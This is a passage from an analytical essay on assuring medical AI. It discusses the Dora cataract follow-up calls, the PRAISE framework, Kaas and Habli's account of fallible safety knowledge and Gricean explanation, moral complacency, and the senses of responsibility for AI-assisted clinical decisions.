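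The absence of those groups matters more because the benefits and risks have no common scale. Suppose Dora saves a retired patient a bus journey, deprives a trainee of practice and slightly raises a consultant's risk of being sued. Health economists often compare treatments by the years of life they add, adjusted for quality, but that measure doesn't obviously capture the effects on the trainee or the consultant. Kaas and colleagues call this the problem of incommensurability and leave it for future work.

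People can compare unlike things, as when they choose between a better-paid job and a shorter commute. PRAISE relies on this kind of judgement, since participants need to agree on a distribution rather than add it up. But the answer then depends heavily on whose judgement it is. The Dora team could estimate how a doctor would weigh legal risk against free time, but it couldn't find out whether frontline doctors would accept that trade-off.

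The team had ethics approval to record participants' views in wider workshops. It does not appear to have published any results, and it is unclear whether the workshops took place.

### Dora since 2023

Use of Dora has grown considerably since the workshops. The University of York's *AI Trial Expands Patient Access with Multilingual Clinical Consultations* (2025) reports that Dora had handled more than 60,000 NHS appointments by July 2025. An undated profile by SBRI Healthcare, which has funded work on Dora, reports figures of 16 trusts and more than 75,000 consultations.

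The evidence from routine use is broadly encouraging. Higham and colleagues, who had presented earlier results at the conference where the figure of 1,015 calls appeared, reported that 1,213 patients completed a call and 767 of them (63%) had no concerns. Four of the 767 needed an unexpected change in their care within two weeks. But the hospitals saw or telephoned only 120 of the 767 in the three months after surgery, so some problems without symptoms could have gone unnoticed. *Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care*, a review of the field, treats the 2024 accuracy results as grounds for further evaluation but not for replacing conventional visits everywhere.

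Ufonia is now working on one of the inequalities the workshops identified. It planned a trial of Dora with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, involving 800 patients and ten languages other than English. York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy is helping to develop the safety framework. Because each patient is to have a standard face-to-face appointment after Dora's call, the trial should be better than the original study at revealing problems that a telephone call would miss. There is no sign that the PRAISE workshops prompted the project, and Meinert and colleagues had separately recommended services in several languages.

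*Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* (Sevgi, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a focus group held with seven Turkish speakers in May 2025 to prepare for the trial. After listening to a recorded call, the participants were willing to accept such calls for routine follow-up if they had notice in advance, a way to check who was calling, and a clinician for anything complicated. The researchers consulted the group about design, and did not take participants through PRAISE or ask frontline clinicians about blame.

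In English, Dora still follows a rule-based conversation with set questions, according to Sevgi and colleagues. The multilingual trial version will instead use a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to hold a more open conversation. Fixed rules will still determine whether the patient is flagged, and clinicians will still review the reports.

A more open conversation might suit patients who struggled to fit their symptoms into simple answers, but it also gives the system more opportunities to say something misleading. The 2023 findings on deception and patient safety therefore can't be assumed to hold for the new version. Someone would need to review those parts of the argument again, using evidence from the new calls.

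## Philosophical arguments about safety knowledge, complacency and responsibility

Kaas and Habli argue that a person who reads a good safety case and believes it can gain fallible knowledge, meaning knowledge whose justification does not rule out error. So even a fresh review of Dora's open conversations couldn't make anyone certain that they are safe.

Their main example is a system for intensive care patients who can't breathe unaided and have a tube in the windpipe connecting them to a ventilator. Removing the tube (extubation) too early or too late can harm the patient. The system predicts when a patient is ready, and a clinician makes the decision.

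### When a safety claim counts as knowledge

The dispute about how strong a lift's cables should be involves both a value judgement, in choosing a threshold, and a question of fact, which is whether the lift meets it. For the ventilator system, a hospital might require that no more than two in a hundred patients the system classifies as ready need the tube put back. That limit reflects a view about how much harm is tolerable. According to Kaas and Habli, the claim that the system is "safe enough" only describes whether it meets the threshold, because the value judgement was made when the threshold was chosen.

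This separation is harder to maintain in practice, as they concede in a footnote. Suppose the hospital tries the system on a hundred patients and one needs the tube put back. The true rate could still be five in a hundred, so the hospital has to decide whether to run a larger trial. How much evidence it should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is another value judgement.

Philosophers long treated knowledge as justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier showed that a person can have a justified true belief by luck. For example, an engineer might read excellent test results for the ventilator system without realising that a colleague has mislabelled the file. The results belong to an older version, but the new version happens to be just as safe. The engineer's belief that the new version is safe is true and justified, yet most people would hesitate to call it knowledge. Kaas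 and Habli therefore add a condition from process reliabilism, which requires the belief to come from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. Reading and understanding the right test results could be such a process.

Even fallible knowledge has to be true. If patients later come to harm because the system is less safe than the hospital believed, the hospital had good reasons to believe the system was safe but didn't know that it was. A safety case can therefore justify a belief without guaranteeing that it is knowledge. The account still explains why a critic can't dismiss a safety claim merely by pointing out that it might be wrong.

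The weakest part of the account is the reliability condition. Kaas and Habli note that people typically write safety cases to persuade someone, and that other researchers have documented fallacies in them. A case that an independent assessor has spent months attacking is probably more reliable than one a vendor wrote to win a contract. Whether reading safety cases produces knowledge therefore depends partly on how often their conclusions are true, which is an empirical question. Kaas and Habli don't offer a track record, and any record for systems that learn from data would be short.

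A stricter standard would require a justification to be indefeasible, meaning that no further true information would undermine it. Kaas and Habli mention indefeasibility only to distinguish it from the infallibility they are discussing. The indefeasibility standard would make an assessor's job clearer, since they could look for facts that might defeat the argument and record why each one doesn't. They could still miss one, so this standard wouldn't provide certainty either.

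### Why certainty is out of reach for AI

Kaas and Habli argue that AI would rule out certainty even if the informal reasoning of a safety case did not, and they give several reasons:

- Developers may want one thing from a system and get another, because a learning algorithm works without a full specification of the behaviour they intend.
- A clinician can see that the ventilator system used a patient's level of sedation and mode of ventilation, but not why it combined them into a particular prediction. Even its designers might not understand this from looking at every connection in the network.
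- Developers increasingly build general-purpose systems without a particular setting in mind, and other organisations then adapt them.
- One system can affect a very large number of people. If a hospital in Tokyo uses a ventilator system trained on patients in London, it might systematically misjudge who is ready.

The last problem gets worse with foundation models, which are large models that many organisations adapt for their own purposes. A flaw in the original model can turn up in many products.

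These are good reasons for caution, but they don't apply only to AI. Nobody has infallible knowledge that a lift is safe either, since a cable could have a flaw that every inspection missed. Kaas and Habli's more important claim, made almost in passing, is that the scale of AI systems makes even fallible knowledge of their safety difficult to establish. For a lift, we have good theories of how steel fails and a long record of lifts in similar buildings, but the Tokyo hospital would have to collect much of its evidence itself.

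### The argument about human extinction

Kaas and Habli allow one exception to their claim that nobody can have infallible knowledge about AI safety, but they consider it trivial. If someone assumes that harm is all but certain, or that it would be severe enough, it follows that the system is unsafe. They say that people who worry about extinction make the second assumption. In their paraphrase, these people accept that the likelihood of developing a superintelligent AI that maximises paperclips is "infinitesimally small" at present, but argue that the outcome would be so terrible that we must work to prevent it now. They then conclude that failing to do this work will certainly lead to extinction. Kaas and Habli reply that this certainty comes from a questionable premise.

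This is a weak version of the argument. A severe outcome isn't certain just because it is severe, and to worry about extinction, people need only think its probability is too large to neglect, given what is at stake. Engineers reason this way about nuclear reactors, where even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a meltdown each year would be far too high.

Kaas and Habli would have a point if the probability were infinitesimal, because imagining a bad enough disaster could then justify almost any precaution. But many people who make the argument think the probability is much higher, so the disagreement is mainly about the probability. The present likelihood doesn't settle this, because the argument is about systems that people may build later, and AI has become much more capable since the paper appeared in 2024.

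Their own theory is also compatible with the argument. If people can have fallible knowledge that a system is safe, they can have fallible knowledge that one is dangerous, so warnings, like safety cases, don't need to be infallible.

### Explaining the ventilator system to a patient

A hospital that has good reason to think the system is safe still has to explain this to people who can't read the technical evidence. Kaas and Habli turn here to the philosopher of language Paul Grice, who observed that people in a conversation usually share some purpose and try to say what serves it. Grice described this cooperation with four maxims. Quantity means giving as much information as the conversation needs and no more. Quality means not saying what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. Relation means being relevant, and manner means being clear, brief and orderly.

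Relevance matters most to Kaas and Habli because the same fact can be enough for one listener and useless to another. A developer might tell a colleague that the ventilator system is safe to deploy because its AUC-ROC, a standard measure of performance, is 0.94. A clinician would need to be told that if we picked one patient who was ready and one who was not, the system would give the ready patient the higher score about 94 times in 100. The clinician should also ask how many patients the system would wrongly call ready, because the AUC-ROC doesn't measure that.

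In one of the paper's imagined exchanges, a patient asks how the clinician can be sure that the system will predict correctly. The clinician answers that such procedures always carry risks, that the machine only assists and that its predictions are consistent with the clinician's own judgement. The clinician then says they are confident it will be correct. Kaas and Habli consider this a good answer for a patient with no medical or technical background, though they accept that a software engineer might want more detail.

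The answer is clear and polite, but it contains almost no evidence. The clinician doesn't say how often the system has been wrong, or what the staff would do if it were wrong about this patient. The reassurance about consistency is also odd, because a machine that always agreed with the clinician would add little. The patient has most reason to worry when the two disagree.

The patient might still gain knowledge from the answer, as we often do by trusting people who know more than we do. If this clinician expresses confidence only after studying good evidence, trusting the clinician is a reliable way to form beliefs. But a clinician who had simply got used to the machine could give the same answer. The maxim of quality forbids answering without adequate evidence, but the patient can't tell from the answer whether the clinician has obeyed it.

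An exchange can persuade someone without being well founded. Kaas and Habli rule this out by assuming that the speaker's belief is already true and justified, and then judge the exchange partly by how efficiently it persuades the listener. That assumption is too generous for a sales meeting or a regulatory hearing, where the listener is trying to find out whether the belief is justified.

Their exchange between a regulator and a developer is better. The regulator asks whether the system performs differently without access to patients' ethnicity, gender and age. The developer admits that nobody has trained such a version, and warns that removing these features might not prevent bias. The warning is reasonable, because other features can carry much of the same information. The regulator now knows which experiment is missing and can ask for it.

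Kaas and Habli suggest that when a clinician asks which features the system uses, extra detail about age, gender and ethnicity could make the answer less relevant. Yet a clinician whose patients differ from those in the training data might care about that detail as much as the regulator does. People can't ask about a problem they have never heard of, so a speaker who leaves out whatever the listener hasn't asked for may leave out the most important fact. A safer rule would be to volunteer the main known weaknesses and let the listener decide how far to pursue them.

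### The maxims and PRAISE's transparency principle

The maxims fit well with the part of PRAISE that Kaas wrote. Porter and colleagues apply the transparency principle both to the AI system and to the process of assuring it. According to Science of Intelligence, Kaas also studied how transparency can help or hinder other ethical principles. The maxims explain why disclosure alone isn't enough. A company that published every number inside the ventilator system's network would violate the maxim of quantity by giving too much information, and most patients would understand the system no better.

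The maxims also give reviewers of a PRAISE argument practical questions to ask, such as whether a patient leaflet contains the error rate and whether the company has evidence for every statement in it. Reviewers could also test whether patients understand the leaflet. Kaas and Habli didn't try the maxims on real patients, so it is unknown whether explanations that follow them leave people better informed.

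The speakers in their exchanges are all human, but patients increasingly hear explanations from machines. Grice's maxim of quality concerns what a speaker believes, and it is doubtful whether a machine believes anything in the relevant sense. We can still use the maxims to judge a machine's words, since a false or confusing sentence misleads a patient whether a person or a machine produced it. People can also learn from a machine that isn't a cooperative speaker, as they do from a reliable thermometer.

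People infer more from speech than from a thermometer reading. If a nurse in Tokyo says that the ventilator system did well in its London trial, a patient will naturally assume that the result applies in Tokyo too. A nurse who knew otherwise would be misleading the patient, who could complain. When a machine produces the same sentence, the patient can safely draw that inference only if the designers made sure of it. Their safety case should therefore cover both the accuracy of the machine's words and what patients are likely to conclude from them.

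### Reckoning without judgement

The patient's trust in the clinician is reasonable only if the clinician has kept thinking about the machine's advice. Kaas worried that people would stop thinking about such advice. He warned of moral complacency in his 2022 thesis and developed the idea in *The perfect technological storm*, where he defines it as a state in which people abdicate responsibility for decisions and behaviour that result from using AI.

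Kaas's argument begins with the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's distinction between reckoning and judgement. Reckoning is calculation, which machines can do extraordinarily well. Judgement is the considered thought of someone who has ethical commitments and acts responsibly on them. Kaas holds that AI systems reckon but do not judge, and he is most concerned about machines that are supposed to replace people entirely in work that needs judgement.

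*On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* quotes two fears that Smith had. One was that we will rely on reckoning where a situation requires judgement. The other was that we will be so impressed by reckoning that we come to expect people to think the same way. For example, a hospital might begin to rate its doctors by how often they agree with the software.

Kaas and Habli's paper opens with a story that shows how complacency could develop, although they use it to introduce a different question. Clara is a doctor at the end of a long shift. Software now handles the routine calls that used to give her a rest, so she spends most of her day on cases another system has marked urgent. She examines Peter, who has diabetes and chest pain, and fears he is about to have a heart attack. A new diagnostic system, HIPPOCRATES, predicts that he won't have one in the next three months. Exhausted and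 frustrated by the disagreement, Clara recommends a standard treatment and sends him on his way.

Kaas argues that three problems together make people like Clara vulnerable. The first is opacity. If Clara can't see why HIPPOCRATES's output conflicts with her judgment, she can't easily tell whether it reflects something she missed. The second is overtrust, also called automation bias. People may follow a machine without looking at the available evidence, or follow it even when they know the evidence contradicts it. The third is uncertainty about who is responsible, which makes it easier for Clara to feel that the decision wasn't really hers.

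Each problem makes the others worse. Clara might stop overtrusting the system if she could inspect its reasons, and she might insist on seeing them if she knew she would have to answer for the result. A hospital that addresses only one problem may therefore achieve less than it hopes. For example, explaining each prediction won't help much if nobody has time to read the explanations.

The argument explains how complacency could arise, but not how often it does. The same pressures can also have the opposite effect. Some people distrust a system because it is opaque, and a doctor who is unsure about the law may order extra tests. In the incident during Dora's routine use, a human checker overruled a correct warning from the machine. Before deciding whether to tell its staff to trust the software less, a hospital would need to measure how often they accept its mistakes and how often they overrule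 it when it is right.

Relying on someone else's judgement isn't always complacent. Clara might reasonably defer to a heart specialist, for example. Kaas thinks a machine is different because, unlike a specialist, it has no commitments to patients. But a machine could be more accurate than the specialist, and ignoring it would then also be irresponsible. Clara is therefore responsible for deciding when trusting the machine is justified, and she needs evidence about patients like Peter to do that.

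Kaas fears that complacency will make us lose meaningful human control. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, according to *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*. One objection to these weapons was that it would be hard to hold anyone responsible for what they did, and the usual response was to keep a person involved. But a person supervising a system that works too fast or on too large a scale may have no real influence over it. Clara is formally in charge of Peter's treatment, but her control is meaningful only if she has the time and information to disagree with HIPPOCRATES.

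### Who is responsible for Peter's heart attack?

Suppose Peter has a heart attack ten days later, and that Clara would have kept him in hospital if HIPPOCRATES had agreed with her. People will ask who is responsible, and they may mean different things by the word. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four senses of it, adapting a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Kaas isn't among the paper's eight authors, who work in computer science, law and philosophy at York, and PhilPeople lists no other York paper on responsibility among Kaas's publications. The work is linked by funding, because a York project on responsibility for autonomous systems helped to pay for the paper on safety knowledge.

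*Causal responsibility* is the broadest sense. It covers anyone or anything that was one of the causes of the outcome, even if it wasn't the main one. The York paper suggests a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. HIPPOCRATES's prediction meets this test because without it the remaining conditions would not have been enough to send Peter home. If Clara had decided to discharge him before she saw the prediction, it would not have been a cause. The hospital is also causally responsible if the workload it gave Clara contributed to her decision.

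*Role-responsibility* covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. HIPPOCRATES has the task of predicting heart attacks, but the York authors hold that an AI system can't have moral or legal duties. Clara has both kinds of duty towards Peter. The paper adds that a role should be clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable and free of conflict with the person's other duties. If the hospital expects Clara to check every prediction but gives her two minutes per patient, it has assigned her a role she can't perform.

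*Legal liability* means being subject to a legal penalty or a claim for compensation. In a negligence case, a court would compare Clara's conduct with that of a reasonable person doing the same job. The developer may have separate duties. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires producers of high-risk systems to assess before deployment whether those systems conform to its rules.

*Moral responsibility* has two parts in the York framework. Clara is an author of the decision to send Peter home, so the decision is attributable to her. Whether she also deserves blame depends on things like how much control she had and what she could have known. We might conclude that the decision was hers but that most of the blame belongs to the managers who ignored complaints about exhausted staff.

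HIPPOCRATES can be responsible only in the causal sense and for its task. Philosophers have given many reasons for denying that machines are moral agents, such as their lack of consciousness or understanding. Porter and colleagues rely on the claim that AI systems do not act voluntarily, because they can't choose not to act as they do. This needs more defence, since a determinist could say the same of Clara. In his thesis, Kaas uses "moral agent" differently, applying it to machines because they can affect human well-being. The two positions are compatible if Kaas means only that a machine's actions can be better or worse, which doesn't imply that anyone should blame the machine.

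The four senses also clarify what a complacent person gives up. If Clara stops checking predictions, she neglects the duties of her role but does not escape legal liability. If the hospital made it hard for her to question the system, she could be complacent and also become a moral crumple zone. Training her to be more vigilant would address the complacency but not the unfairness.

The York framework is meant to expose cases where one person carries too much responsibility or another evades it. Its example is a fictitious collision between a crewless ship and a crewed one, with diagrams that show who is responsible for what. The method should make an investigation more precise, but two people who agree on every line in the diagram could still disagree about how much checking a hospital may fairly expect of a tired doctor.

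### Why PRAISE treats responsibility separately

Porter and colleagues noted when they designed PRAISE that responsibility is one of the values that appear most often in published principles for AI. They also named the question of who is morally accountable and legally liable as one of the ethical problems that autonomous systems raise. But responsibility isn't one of PRAISE's five principles, and the group left it to a separate argument.

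There is a good case for the division because PRAISE compares groups, whereas responsibility for Peter's heart attack depends on what particular people did, what they knew and what their jobs required. A hospital could distribute the benefits and risks of HIPPOCRATES fairly and still have a doctor who acted negligently. Combining both questions in one argument would also make it much longer and might make each question harder to follow.

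The separation can't be complete, though, under PRAISE's own test of reasonable rejection. Peter could reasonably reject a system if nobody would have to compensate him for its mistakes, and Clara could reject one that made her liable for predictions she had no time to check. This problem came up in the Dora workshops' discussion of clinicians' legal risks. A hospital that uses PRAISE therefore needs to settle who will answer for the system's errors before it can claim that its use is ethically acceptable.
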